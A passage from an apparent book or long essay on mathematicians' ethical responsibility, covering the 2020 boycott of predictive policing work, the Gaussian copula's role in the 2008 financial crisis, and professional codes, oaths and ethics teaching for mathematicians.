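The *Notices* printed the letter in October 2020 with three replies. Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin wrote one, the algebraist Daniel Krashen, who also wrote a separate article, wrote another, and Sol Garfunkel wrote the third. *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons*, a rejoinder by the Just Mathematics Collective, quotes the first two at length and says all three opposed the boycott "in spirit".

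Daubechies, Miller and Rudin complained that the boycott had no stated demands and no conditions for ending it. They argued that if software based on mathematics leads to racist results, mathematicians ought to help correct it, and that walking away would be irresponsible. Krashen argued that police patrols would continue regardless, and that mathematicians who refused to help design them could do little about police bias. He also warned against personal attacks on colleagues who had spent years on the problem.

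The Just Mathematics Collective had formed that summer, and some of its members had helped write the letter, but the group went much further. In *Abolition Mathematics* (2021), it describes its aim as a world without prisons or policing. Its rejoinder argues that the police exist to protect an unjust economic and racial order, so giving them even a perfectly unbiased algorithm would be "an act of oppression". It compares better software to equipment designed to make slave-catching more humane.

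That argument makes all the evidence about PredPol irrelevant, because people who want to abolish the police don't need the Oakland simulation. It also won't persuade people who want to keep the police, since they will reject the comparison with slave-catchers. Grothendieck's earlier case against military money had a similar problem once he decided that all research was harmful.

The collective had a more practical answer to the complaint about conditions. It admitted that most signers were unlikely ever to be asked to work for the police. It said the boycott was meant to make such work less acceptable in the profession, as Beilinson had hoped to do with work for the NSA, and so had no end point. The collective replied to the complaint about personal attacks by saying that the letter had not targeted anyone by name. That was true, but the student chapters had named Bertozzi throughout their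 own letter.

### Engagement or refusal

The best argument for working with the police is that somebody has to decide where patrols go. In Los Angeles, the alternative to the algorithm was an analyst, and nobody can rerun an analyst's judgement on old data to look for bias. PredPol's founders had published their method, so Lum and Isaac could test it, and Ensign and colleagues could propose a fix.

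They propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, with a larger share discarded where officers patrol more often. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A gets 90 of every 100 patrols and B gets 10, and each patrol finds one crime. Police would record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90 per cent of A's and 10 per cent of B's leaves nine in each, matching the equal levels of crime. In simulations with the Oakland data, this kept PredPol's forecasts close to the correct split. A police department could use the method without the company's help, because it changes the data before they enter the software.

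But neither team had needed to work for the police to do this. They needed a published algorithm and access to the records, which is much what the letter demanded in calling for public audits. Mathematicians who refuse to build forecasts for the police can still examine them from outside if the police and the companies release enough information. Working on the inside is more useful when they don't, and PredPol had not released its raw predictions. An insider may see those data but may also have to keep them confidential.

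The case for refusal is strongest where the mathematician has no control over what happens next. The repair can change which street an officer patrols, but not whom the officer stops there. The designers can also lose control of what people believe about the model. One police captain, quoted in the AMS blog post, said, "It's PredPol, and it's going to reduce crime", though the company's own founders had not shown that it reduced crime any better than an analyst did. A 2019 external review of eight years of use in Los Angeles found it difficult to draw conclusions about the system's effect on crime. With so little evidence of a benefit, a mathematician had good reason not to build or endorse the product.

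A boycott of all police work is harder to defend, because it could also prevent work that holds the police to account. A mathematician studying whether officers stop Black drivers unfairly may need the department's cooperation to get complete records.

### What changed afterwards

Some police departments had rejected PredPol years before the letter. Milpitas, California, dropped the software in 2014, nearby Richmond later cancelled its contract, and Oakland decided not to buy it, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. Police in the area doubted that knowing where a crime might happen would help them prevent it. The Los Angeles police, the best-known customer, stopped using PredPol in April 2020, two months before the letter, and blamed the pandemic's effect on their budget.

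The possible result closest in time to the letter was a ban on predictive policing in Santa Cruz, the company's home city. The city council passed it in late June 2020, about a week after the letter's date. But the city's police chief had suspended the software in 2017, and the council voted during the same protests that had prompted the letter. The mathematicians may have given the council another reason to act, but it would probably have voted the same way without them.

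PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in March 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company best known for gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and acquired some of its patents. SoundThinking already sold a rival system for directing patrols, so police could still buy this kind of forecast. Nor could the letter withdraw the formula, which anyone could read in the 2015 paper.

The most important new law is the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, the kind PredPol sold.

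In mathematics, ICERM held a summer programme on data science and social justice in 2022, which was close to what the letter had asked of universities, although many mathematicians were already interested in the subject. The AMS never adopted the boycott. Nobody has published a count of mathematicians who gave up police work because of the letter. The clearest loss to any individual was the loss of Bertozzi's lecture, which came four days before the date on the letter.

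## Were mathematicians to blame for the 2008 financial crisis?

Eleven years before the boycott of police work, mathematicians faced a far more public accusation over another published formula. American house prices had collapsed, and banks around the world had lost so much on investments built from mortgages that governments had to rescue them. In the Wired article *Recipe for Disaster*, subtitled "The Formula that Killed Wall Street", Salmon (2009) blamed a formula that David Li, an actuary working in finance, had published in 2000.

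### How Li's formula works

Li's method became a standard way to value collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make a CDO, a bank pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the repayments, called tranches. Holders of the lowest tranche bear the first losses, and holders of the top tranche lose nothing until every tranche below is wiped out. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) write in *The Devil is in the Tails* that the top tranche was typically worth about 80 per cent of the pool, so a fifth of the pool had to default before its holders lost anything. A pool of mediocre loans could therefore produce a large tranche with the best credit rating, AAA.

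The safety of the top tranche depends on how likely the loans are to default together. In a pool of two loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, a junior investor loses money if either loan defaults, and a senior investor loses only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But a recession would hurt both borrowers at once, so the real chance is higher, and nobody can work it out from the two 5 per cent figures alone.

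Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, supplied the missing information with a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. The version banks adopted, the Gaussian copula, gives each loan a random score from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Five per cent of such scores fall below −1.645, so a loan with a 5 per cent chance of default defaults when its score is below that level. The two scores have a correlation ρ, and

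P(both default) = Φ₂(−1.645, −1.645; ρ)

where Φ₂ gives the probability that both scores fall below the stated levels.

| Correlation ρ | Both default (senior investor loses) | At least one defaults (junior investor loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% | 9.29% |
| 0.6 | 1.55% | 8.45% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 makes the senior investor's loss six times as likely, while the junior investor becomes slightly safer.

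A system called CreditMetrics already did this calculation for a single year. Li applied it to the time until each loan defaults, much as actuaries model how long people live, so that a bank could value a contract of any length. A pool of 100 loans has 4,950 pairs, but users commonly assumed the same correlation for every pair, so one number determined how the whole pool behaved. This made the method fast and easy to use, and by the end of 2004 the three main rating agencies had adopted it.

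### Why it makes disasters too rare

When ρ is 0.6 and each of the two loans has a 5 per cent chance of default, if one defaults, the other does too in 31 per cent of cases (1.55 divided by 5). The figure falls to 19 per cent if each loan has a 1 per cent chance of default, and to about 9 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance. For any correlation below 1, it approaches zero as defaults become rarer. Statisticians say that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. In the model, the most extreme events are almost unrelated, though in a real crisis they tend to happen together.

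Other copulas don't have this flaw. Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 pairs of values from the Gaussian copula and 5,000 from the Gumbel copula, both with an overall correlation of about 0.7. Both values exceeded 2 in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. Both exceeded 3 in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs. A bank that checked only the correlation would have seen no difference between the two models.

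Mathematicians had known about the problem since 1960, when Sibuya proved the result. Paul Embrechts, a mathematician in Zurich, explained the danger to risk managers in a 1998 report with two colleagues, and raised it again in a talk at Columbia University in March 1999. During the coffee break, Li came up to him and said he wanted to apply copulas to the new credit products. In 2001 Embrechts and six others warned the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that statistical models underestimated the risk of joint losses. They urged the committee to "reconsider before it is too late." According to Donnelly and Embrechts, it hardly reacted.

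Li had presented several copulas in his own paper and written that the problem "has no unique solution". In September 2005, after hedge funds had lost money on trades based on the model, the Wall Street Journal described the model's limits on its front page. Li told the newspaper, "The most dangerous part is when people believe everything coming out of it."

Donnelly and Embrechts compare blaming Li to blaming Einstein's E = mc² for the atomic bomb. The comparison is too generous to Li, because he had proposed the copula for valuing credit products, whereas Einstein had not proposed his equation as a way to build bombs. Their claim that experts gave warnings is stronger. They also admit that academics had not grasped how much money depended on these models.

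### The quarrel in France

French mathematicians took the accusation personally because they had trained so many quants, the specialists who build models for banks. Almost every French science university had a programme in financial mathematics by April 2009, according to La Recherche (2009). The probabilist Nicole El Karoui had helped found one of the best-known programmes, in Paris.

In November 2008 Michel Rocard, a former Socialist prime minister of France, told Le Monde that mathematics teachers were showing students how to make a killing on the stock market, and were unknowingly committing something like a crime against humanity. The publication Maths A Venir Express cited the remark when it asked El Karoui and others whether mathematicians had been sorcerer's apprentices. Rocard had identified a real connection between mathematics teaching and finance, since banks did hire the students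 for what their professors had taught them. But his charge makes no sense in law, where a crime against humanity requires an attack on civilians that the perpetrator knows about.

Defenders of financial mathematics answered that finance needed its models. In *Haro sur la finance*, Chemillier-Gendreau and Jouini pointed out that derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, had helped airlines survive swings in the price of oil and let Airbus build aircraft in the eurozone and sell them in dollars. They blamed both the regulators and the people who used the models. This is a good defence of derivatives in general, but the usefulness of an airline's fuel contract is little evidence that anyone needed CDOs made from risky mortgages. Gombaud (2010), in *La responsabilité des mathématiques appliquées à la finance dans la crise*, found a middle position in the French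 debate, which held that mathematics bore a real but indirect responsibility.

In 2010 the dispute reached *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, a magazine co-edited by Chandler Davis, who had opposed the Vietnam War. In *Mathematics and Finance* (2010), the French mathematician Marc Rogalski described finance as a weapon in the "class struggle for the division of surplus value" and asked why the nation should pay universities to steer students towards "this partisan activity". Ivar Ekeland, who worked in financial mathematics, replied in *Response to Rogalski* (2010) that if bets go wrong, "mathematicians cannot help, but governments can".

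In *Finance and Mathematics* (2011), Jonathan Korman, who later wrote about mathematicians and the NSA, quoted both men and sided mostly with Rogalski. He asked whether students and their advisers were supposed to wait for governments to act. He put most of the blame on mathematics departments, which in his view recruited graduate students as cheap teachers, trained them in subjects where nobody was hiring, and so pushed them into banking. Of the 76 people who took mathematics doctorates at Toronto between 2002 and 2009, he found 18 in the private sector, 14 of them in finance. Only four of the 18 had specialised in financial mathematics. The sample is small and Toronto is Canada's banking centre, but the figures support his claim that many graduates entered finance without having planned to.

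Timothy Johnson explained financial mathematics to British policymakers during the crisis. He agreed with Ekeland at first, but changed his mind after studying the history of probability. In *Finance and Mathematics* (2015) he argues that mathematicians should stay in finance and insist that their subject is about fairness. The subject's central rule is that a correct price gives nobody a guaranteed profit, which medieval scholars had treated as a moral requirement. But a price can satisfy that rule and still rest on a very bad estimate of how many homeowners will stop paying their mortgages.

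### The Modelers' Manifesto

In January 2009, two well-known quants, Emanuel Derman (a physicist who had worked at Goldman Sachs) and Paul Wilmott (a British mathematician who trained quants), proposed their own remedy in the Financial Modelers' Manifesto. The manifesto argued that finance is unlike physics because no equation can exactly describe markets, which consist of people. It warned that every model is a simplification and that the danger lies in forgetting what the model leaves out.

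The manifesto ended with a "Modelers' Hippocratic Oath". Modellers who take it promise to remember that the world "doesn't satisfy my equations" and not to be overly impressed by mathematics. They also promise to explain any sacrifice of realism for elegance, and to state a model's assumptions instead of giving its users false comfort. Finally, they acknowledge that their work may affect society in ways they cannot understand.

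Like the oaths proposed for mathematicians in general, this one had no way to be enforced. It required only honesty about models, so a quant could keep every promise while helping to sell a product that he thought would ruin its buyers. It also would have done little good if the people using the models already knew the models were bad.

### What the banks' modellers knew

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears had started interviewing quants before the crisis, which makes their evidence unusually valuable. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014) reports that five of the eight quants they interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four of the five disliked it, including three who had helped to develop it. One called it "fundamentally flawed". All but one of the banks in the study kept using it.

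The main reason was how banks counted profit. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for 100 and a model values it at 95. The bank could record the difference of 5 as profit on the first day or spread it evenly over ten years. Traders wanted all of it at once because their bonuses depended on that year's profit, and many would have left before the ten years were up. Auditors allowed banks to record the profit immediately if they could point to market data for the model's inputs and show that they had protected themselves against price changes. Both the auditors and the bank's own risk controllers checked these two conditions with the model everyone else used.

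A quant with a better model could therefore gain little from using it. One quant asked MacKenzie and Spears to imagine inventing a "fantastic" new model. Other banks would still set prices with the Gaussian copula, so trades correctly protected under the new model would look wrong and could lose money for years. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the standard version of the copula, but the bank adopted it internally only after its competitors had.

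Even so, the trading desks where these quants worked lost around a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The ruinous losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion. Banks and investors had largely left the analysis of these CDOs to the rating agencies. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it used, he got a blank stare.

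The agencies did use Gaussian models, but they made worse mistakes in choosing the inputs. From 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between similar mortgage securities, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. The agencies also estimated default rates from years in which house prices had almost always risen, an error that a better copula would not have corrected. In the two-loan example, doubling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 roughly doubles the senior investor's risk. If the loans' true chance of default is 20 per cent instead of 5, the risk rises more than ninefold, from 0.71 to 6.6 per cent, even with the correlation left at 0.3.

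Some people deliberately exploited the agencies' models, using mathematics they understood well. Two interviewees had written programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large AAA tranche, and a third interviewee's firm sold software to do this. High yields usually mean high risk, so these programs searched for risks that the ratings missed.

The insurer AIG failed for a different reason. It had promised to compensate banks if the safest tranches defaulted, and by March 2009 it had lost nothing to such defaults. But its contracts also required it to hand over cash as security whenever the tranches fell in price or its own credit rating dropped. It had handed over $32.8 billion by the end of September 2008, and the American government had to rescue it. Donnelly and Embrechts report that AIG had not modelled the risk of these demands until 2007, so in this case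 the company used too little mathematics.

The evidence favours incentives over a bad formula as the main explanation for the crisis. It also shows that the usual defence of the mathematicians, that managers misused their work, is incomplete. Carmona and Sircar (2009), in *Mathematics and the Financial Crisis*, called the attacks on quants a witch-hunt and argued that quants had too little power in banks to be held responsible. A quant who refused to use the standard model would probably have been replaced. But many took bonuses from a system whose weaknesses they understood better than their managers did, and profiting from a harm is one form of complicity. Even Donnelly and Embrechts, who thought it preposterous to blame one man or one model, wrote that the most convoluted CDOs put "to shame the whole quant profession". Some were built from about 150 tranches of other CDOs, and a buyer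 would have had to read 22,500 pages of contracts to check one.

Most mathematicians had no part in this. Professors who trained quants were further from the harm, and Rocard's accusation fits them poorly unless they knew what the banks were doing and did not teach the models' limits.

### What changed in banks and universities

Regulators turned some of the manifesto's promises into duties for banks. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American regulator issued guidance on "model risk", the chance of loss from a wrong or misused model. They told banks to keep a list of their models, record the models' limits and have independent experts challenge them. In April 2026 the American agencies replaced that guidance with a looser version that puts more emphasis on fitting the checks to each bank's size and use of models. Since May 2024, British regulators have expected large banks to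 make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

These rules help most where nobody has examined a model, as with AIG's cash demands. They help less with the problem MacKenzie and Spears describe, because the risk controllers of the 2000s did review models and preferred the one everybody used. Since December 2015, another American rule has dealt with incentives more directly by requiring firms that package mortgages for sale to keep 5 per cent of the risk, though it exempts many ordinary home loans.

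The crisis hardly changed where mathematicians went to work. Le Figaro (December 2012) reported that finance was the largest employer of French mathematicians after teaching and research, and that the crisis had not slowed their move into the industry. In some years, a quarter of the graduates of the École Polytechnique, France's leading engineering school, went into finance. Universities kept their programmes and students continued to apply for the jobs.

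### Fortunes made in finance

Finance also pays for the work of mathematicians who have never worked in it. The largest such donor was James Simons, a distinguished geometer who had been a codebreaker at a Pentagon-funded institute until it dismissed him in 1968 for publicly opposing the Vietnam War. He later founded Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund that looks for statistical patterns in prices, and became a billionaire. In 1994 he and his wife Marilyn set up the Simons Foundation, which supports mathematicians through grants, research institutes and the magazine *Quanta*. In 2022 the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley renamed itself after Simons and his colleague Henry Laufer, after they and their wives gave it $70 million. The gift was many times what the NSA had budgeted for a year of mathematics grants.

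Michael Harris, the number theorist who had organised the *Notices* essays on the NSA, criticised this dependence in his book *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015). He doubted that pure mathematicians could treat finance as other people's ethical problem while living partly on its profits. His argument resembles Grothendieck's objection to the army's 5 per cent, but Renaissance was not an obvious culprit in 2008, because it made its money mainly by trading and did not need to sell mortgage CDOs.

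A better reason for concern is that a private donor decides what to support without voters having a say. In 2021 Simons and his colleagues agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle a long dispute over the fund's taxes. Governments could have spent that money on research too, or on something the public wanted more. But no one has shown that Simons interfered with what his grant holders proved, and departments that are losing federal grants can't easily refuse private ones.

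### Cathy O'Neil's change of career

Cathy O'Neil left a professorship in number theory for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 2007. She then worked at RiskMetrics, which had employed Li when he wrote his paper. She left finance in 2011 and soon joined a banking reform group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, O'Neil (2012) welcomed MacKenzie and Spears's research because she thought too few people noticed the pressures on quants inside banks.

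She also used her blog, mathbabe, to publicise criticism from more established mathematicians. A 2013 post, *Sir Andrew Wiles smacks down unethical use of mathematics for profit*, reported remarks by Andrew Wiles, who had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. At the opening of an Oxford building named after him, he said that banks' abuse of mathematics had tarnished the subject's reputation.

O'Neil thought the same abuse was spreading beyond finance. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) she criticised algorithms that score teachers, job applicants and borrowers, as well as PredPol's crime forecasts. She argued that the worst of them were secret, widely used and harmful to the people they judged. Investors misled by an AAA rating on a bad CDO could at least have hired their own experts, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

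Her book reached far more readers than the exchange between Rogalski and Ekeland. She also started a company that audits algorithms, which gave mathematicians a way to work on the problem without building the systems. But the companies being audited often pay for the audits, which creates the same conflict of interest that the rating agencies had when they took fees from the banks whose CDOs they rated.

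## What professional norms came out of these disputes?

American mathematicians have had a written duty to speak up about dangerous work since 1995, long before Cathy O'Neil's book appeared in 2016. The ethical guidelines of the American Mathematical Society (2005), last revised in 2022, require mathematicians whose work "may affect the public health, safety or general welfare" to disclose its implications "to their employers and to the public, if necessary". If they suffer retaliation, the society "will examine the ways in which it may want to help".

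Professional norms are the standards of conduct that members of a profession expect of one another. The most formal kind is a code of ethics, but some mathematicians have preferred oaths, and others have tried to shape conduct through teaching.

### The American guidelines

The council of the American Mathematical Society (AMS) adopted the guidelines in January 1995, with one abstention and no votes against. Chandler Davis, who had argued against military funding in the 1980s, attended as a representative of the Canadian Mathematical Society. But the guidelines, as printed in the AMS *Council Minutes* (1995), don't mention weapons or military grants, so it is hard to show that the vote on "Star Wars" seven years earlier influenced them.

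The clause about public welfare has kept its 1995 wording through every revision, including the latest, which came after disputes over the financial crisis, the Snowden documents and the boycott of police work. In 2022 the society added advice, absent from the earlier version (American Mathematical Society, 2005), that departments give graduate students access to training for jobs outside universities, in subjects such as data analysis and finance. The new passage includes no advice to teach those students about the harm that such work can do.

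The clause and the promise to whistle-blowers take up 63 of the guidelines' roughly 1,500 words. More than half of the text covers credit for results, plagiarism, refereeing and the running of journals, in much more detail. For example, a published article should carry its submission date. The clause is in a section called "Social Responsibility of Mathematicians", but most of that section is about equal opportunity, conflicts of interest among reviewers and the confidentiality of references. Michael Pearson, then executive director of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), observed in *The Critical Study of Ethics in Mathematics* that the AMS statement "still focuses on professional practice".

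The clause requires disclosure, which is much less demanding than refusal. PredPol's founders had partly met it by publishing their formula. A quant who told his managers that the Gaussian copula was flawed had also partly met it, but would still have had to decide whether telling the public was "necessary".

The clause is least helpful to someone doing secret work. An NSA mathematician who knew of a back door in an encryption standard would have gained nothing by telling the agency, which had put it there, and would have broken the law by telling anyone else. Under the same guidelines, freedom to publish "must sometimes yield to security concerns", though mathematicians should resist excessive secrecy. The AMS gives no advice on what to do when the secret itself endangers the public.

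### Other mathematical societies

The European Mathematical Society's 2012 code of practice is even narrower. It sets out duties for authors, editors, publishers and referees, and for people who use citation counts to judge researchers. *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement* (2022), an article by teachers of ethics at Cambridge, calls plagiarism and the ethics of journal submission real concerns, but "hardly of the same order" as those raised by surveillance or sentencing algorithms.

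The published rules of SIAM, the applied mathematicians' society, mainly cover authorship, plagiarism and behaviour at conferences, although many of its members work outside universities. The MAA, which focuses mostly on university teaching, has a code about conflicts of interest and conduct at its meetings.

Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) is an exception. Like the code for Australian computer professionals, the code it approved in 2018 expects members to identify whom their work might affect and consider those people's interests. The IMA also awards the title of Chartered Mathematician and can revoke it. Employers may value the title, but people can build credit-scoring models without it.

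### Who can enforce a code?

The AMS has had a committee on professional ethics since 1983. The 1995 guidelines allowed it to offer "an avenue of redress" to members "injured in their capacity as mathematicians". This covered a mathematician whose theorem was stolen by a colleague, but not a prisoner whose sentence depended on a bad model. The society also promised to expose serious violations of the rules on credit.

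In January 2019 the American Mathematical Society's council ended the committee's power to investigate violations and mediate disputes. The society's *Council Minutes* (2019) explain that it had taken legal advice and feared being sued for slander or libel. Some at the meeting worried that mathematicians would have nowhere to turn. The council kept the promise to whistle-blowers, which the original proposal would have deleted, but rejected an attempt to keep a sentence about investigating plagiarism in doctoral theses.

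The promise is now even harder to rely on. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Committee on Professional Ethics* page, the committee may not invite complaints, advise on individual cases or make anything public. Yet the guidelines imply that a whistle-blower is more likely to get help after reporting the problem to the society. The council could still decide to help, but it has not told whistle-blowers whom to contact or what help to expect.

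The American Mathematical Society (AMS) has one sanction, available since 2021, which is to revoke the title of Fellow, an honour it gives to distinguished members. The *AMS Fellows Revocation Policy* (2021) lists research misconduct, sexual harassment, racial discrimination and retaliation as possible grounds. The society also reserves the right to consider other behaviour that reflects poorly on the profession, which could in principle include building a harmful system. But except in matters under its own jurisdiction, it relies on findings by other institutions, such as employers and government agencies, and an employer that ordered a harmful system is unlikely to find that its designer did anything wrong.

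During the disputes over weapons, surveillance, policing and finance, no mathematical society used its ethics code to punish a member for how others used their work. The closest case was the cancellation of Andrea Bertozzi's lecture just before the police boycott, but no ethics committee had ruled on her conduct.

### Codes for people with clients

Statisticians started discussing their conduct much earlier because many of them worked for government agencies, in factories or on drug trials. In 1952 a special issue of the *American Statistician* considered standards for business and government. One contributor, James Morton, divided statisticians into groups and excluded the theorist, writing that "we need not concern ourselves with his conduct". Hardy had made a similar exception for real mathematicians. But Morton thought that a statistician hired to find facts needed standards, partly for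 protection against employers who wanted different results.

The American Statistical Association published its first code in the 1980s. By 2018 its guidelines contained 52 items, including duties to clients, the public and the people whose data a statistician uses. In Britain, the Royal Statistical Society went further and ranked these duties. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* quotes its rule that members have an "overriding responsibility to the public good", and that obligations to an employer or client can never displace it. The AMS clause requires mathematicians to inform their employers, but doesn't cover what they should do if the employer carries on regardless.

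Computing professionals have a professional code with a procedure for complaints. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lets anyone report a member, as long as they identify the rule and describe what happened. They must normally file the complaint within 180 days of the violation. That may be enough time to report a stolen program, but the harm from a scoring system can take years to appear. A late complaint goes ahead only if the committee's chair agrees.

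Actuaries, who use records of deaths to set the price of life insurance, have the strictest professional regulation of any mathematical occupation. In the mid-nineteenth century, a new British insurer could attract customers with extravagant promises, collect premiums for years, and go broke before claims came due. Policyholders could not check the insurer's sums, just as rejected borrowers today cannot check how their credit scores were calculated. Parliament regulated the industry and gave much of the supervision to actuaries, whose professional bodies now train members, license them and enforce a code. Actuaries acquired these enforceable duties because a government decided that the public needed protection. No government has yet decided this about mathematicians in general.

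The best-known case of punishment over bad mathematics is that of Roy Meadow, a paediatrician. He testified at the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor whom an English jury convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Meadow told the court that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, which he calculated by squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. If one death made a second ten times as likely, the chance would be 1 in 7.3 million. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, because it is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two babies.

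The Royal Statistical Society publicly criticised the figure in 2001, and a court overturned the conviction in 2003. In 2005 the General Medical Council struck Meadow off the medical register, but judges reversed that decision. The council could act because Meadow held a medical licence, whereas a mathematician who gave the same evidence would have had no licence to revoke.

### What would mathematicians accept?

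Catherine Buell and Piercey (2019), in *Ethics in Mathematics*, asked mathematical societies to expand their codes and suggested the American Statistical Association's as a model. They then worked with Rochelle Tractenberg of Georgetown University to draft guidelines that mathematicians might accept. The three collected items from the codes of the statisticians, the ACM, the AMS and the MAA, and discussed them with about fifty people at the online 2021 Joint Mathematics Meetings.

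In the comparison, the mathematical codes added little, and the MAA's added nothing. The three researchers found 29 themes in the AMS guidelines and dropped 16, mostly because they applied to very few people, such as journal editors. Ten of the remaining 13 were already in the statisticians' code. The three new themes were honest advice about job prospects, fair treatment of temporary staff and responsibility for the quality of doctorates.

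They then asked mathematicians in an online survey whether each of 52 items was an ethical obligation. At least 70 per cent of respondents said yes to 43 of them, and everyone who answered agreed that mathematicians should disclose conflicts of interest. The item with the least support, at 39 per cent, was a duty to teach people to appreciate the practical value of mathematics. One respondent objected that nobody would demand this of the arts. Others thought that certain duties did not apply to pure mathematicians.

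Only 142 people took part, and those who answer a survey on ethics are likely to care about it more than their colleagues do. Saying yes on a form also does not commit anyone to act. The result is still evidence that mathematicians would at least consider a broader code. The final draft, which no mathematical society has to adopt, has 44 items, 11 of them for people who supervise, teach or lead others.

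### Oaths

In 1988 Davis told a conference that he would like to describe an international campaign for a mathematicians' Hippocratic oath, but said he could not because "I do not know that there is any such campaign." The philosopher Colin Rittberg quotes this remark in *Hippocratic Oaths for Mathematicians?* (*Philosophia*, 2022). He found that several people had since proposed such an oath, including the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry in 2019.

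Few people have taken the oaths that have been written. J. P. Brans wrote an "Oath of Prometheus" for operational research, the use of mathematics to plan things like transport and supplies, with separate promises for researchers, teachers, consultants and decision-makers. By 2009 it had 75 signatories. The oath in the quants' Modelers' Manifesto had no more force than Brans's.

Rittberg also examined research on whether taking an oath improves behaviour. He concluded that making mathematicians swear one is not currently a suitable way to encourage good conduct, but that an oath could give them a story about how a good mathematician acts. His comparison of medical schools supports his caution. Medical students in Pakistan swear the original Hippocratic oath, those in the United States swear modern versions, and those in Germany swear none. German doctors still answer to the courts and medical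 regulators, so an oath cannot be their patients' main protection.

Müller, Chiodo and Franklin reach a similar view by working through Louis Lasagna's 1964 version of the doctors' oath. Some of it transfers easily. Doctors promise not to be ashamed to say "I know not" and to call in colleagues, and some modellers would have done well to follow that rule at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They assumed that care homes were more isolated than they were. Nobody had asked the people who ran the homes, and the models failed to predict the outbreaks that followed. Other promises fit badly. For example, the promise to share knowledge gladly conflicts with responsible disclosure of a way to break an encryption system.

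Their strongest point is that the doctors' oath is a reminder of a much larger system of training, ethical review and expulsion, and mathematicians have no such system to swear to uphold. O'Neil favours an oath for data scientists but thinks it would not be enough, since "data scientists are not corporations".

The three prefer a code, and they use negligence law to work out who would count as a mathematician's patient. In 1916 an American court held Buick responsible for injuries to a driver after a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. In 1932, in the case of a woman who fell ill after finding a snail in the ginger beer a friend had bought her in a café, a British court held that a manufacturer must take care to avoid harming anyone it could reasonably foresee its product affecting. By the same reasoning, the builder of a credit-scoring model owes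 care to the borrowers as well as to the bank, and is not excused for failing to think of them if a reasonable person would have done so.

This is a good moral principle for mathematicians, but a less certain legal one. The driver could point to a broken wheel, but a borrower rejected by an algorithm would have to prove that a more careful model would have given a different answer.

### The Cambridge project

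The most sustained attempt to teach mathematicians ethics began in April 2016 with seminars in the mathematics faculty at Cambridge. These grew into the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project. *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo and Bursill-Hall, 2019) describes the project's voluntary 20-hour course, which has no exam. The course's eight topics include modelling, surveillance, biased algorithms, the law and how to avoid being exploited at work.

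One exercise starts with an ordinary calculus problem. An oil company needs a pipe from a rig at sea to a refinery on a straight shore. Suppose that the rig is 3 km offshore, the refinery is 10 km along the coast from the point nearest the rig, and pipe costs £5 million a kilometre under water and £4 million on land. If the pipe comes ashore x km along the coast, the cost in millions is

5√(9 + x²) + 4(10 − x)

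which is lowest when x is 4. The pipe then runs 5 km under water and 6 km on land, and costs £49 million. Once students have the answer, the lecturer asks what else they would want to know. There might be a coral reef on the route. If the only way to avoid it is to run the pipe straight to shore, the cost rises to £55 million. Calculus can tell the students that saving the reef costs £6 million, but not whether the company should pay it.

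In another exercise, groups of students design an impartial algorithm for detecting plagiarism. The lecturer then picks out the value judgements in each design. For instance, if a program flags any essay with more than a certain share of copied text, somebody has to decide how large a share is acceptable and whether quotations count.

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall organise the course like a mathematical argument, first that ethical issues exist in mathematics and then that they exist in all of it. Students tend to accept the first claim but plan to avoid only the few fields they have heard about. No list of examples can prove the second claim, so they argue instead that somebody always pays for mathematical work and has a reason to. This gives every mathematician grounds to ask who is paying and why, but it doesn't show that the answer will be troubling. A university that pays a topologist to teach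 calculus has an interest in the work too. The essayist Reuben Hersh, writing about ethics in 1990, thought the ethical component of pure research was "very small".

The project's best-known idea is its four levels of ethical engagement:

1. realising that mathematical work can raise ethical issues;
2. speaking out to other mathematicians;
3. taking a seat where people make decisions, and learning to talk to managers and politicians;
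4. calling out other people's bad mathematics.

There is also a level 0, for those who think that mathematics has no ethics or that the consequences are someone else's problem. The levels describe much of what happened in earlier disputes. Norbert Wiener reached the second with his open letter, and John von Neumann was well established at the third. Von Neumann's example shows a weakness in the scheme, because a mathematician can reach the third level without wanting to restrain anyone.

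In 2023 Chiodo and Dennis Müller published a *Manifesto for the responsible development of mathematical works*. It divides a project into ten stages, from deciding whether to start to maintaining the finished product, with questions to consider at each one. It is more useful in practice than the four levels, which describe a person, because a whole team, including its managers, can apply it to a particular model. A team that follows it has to consider who might be affected before choosing its equations. But the Manifesto is voluntary, so a company can skip any question it profits from not asking.

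### Does teaching change conduct?

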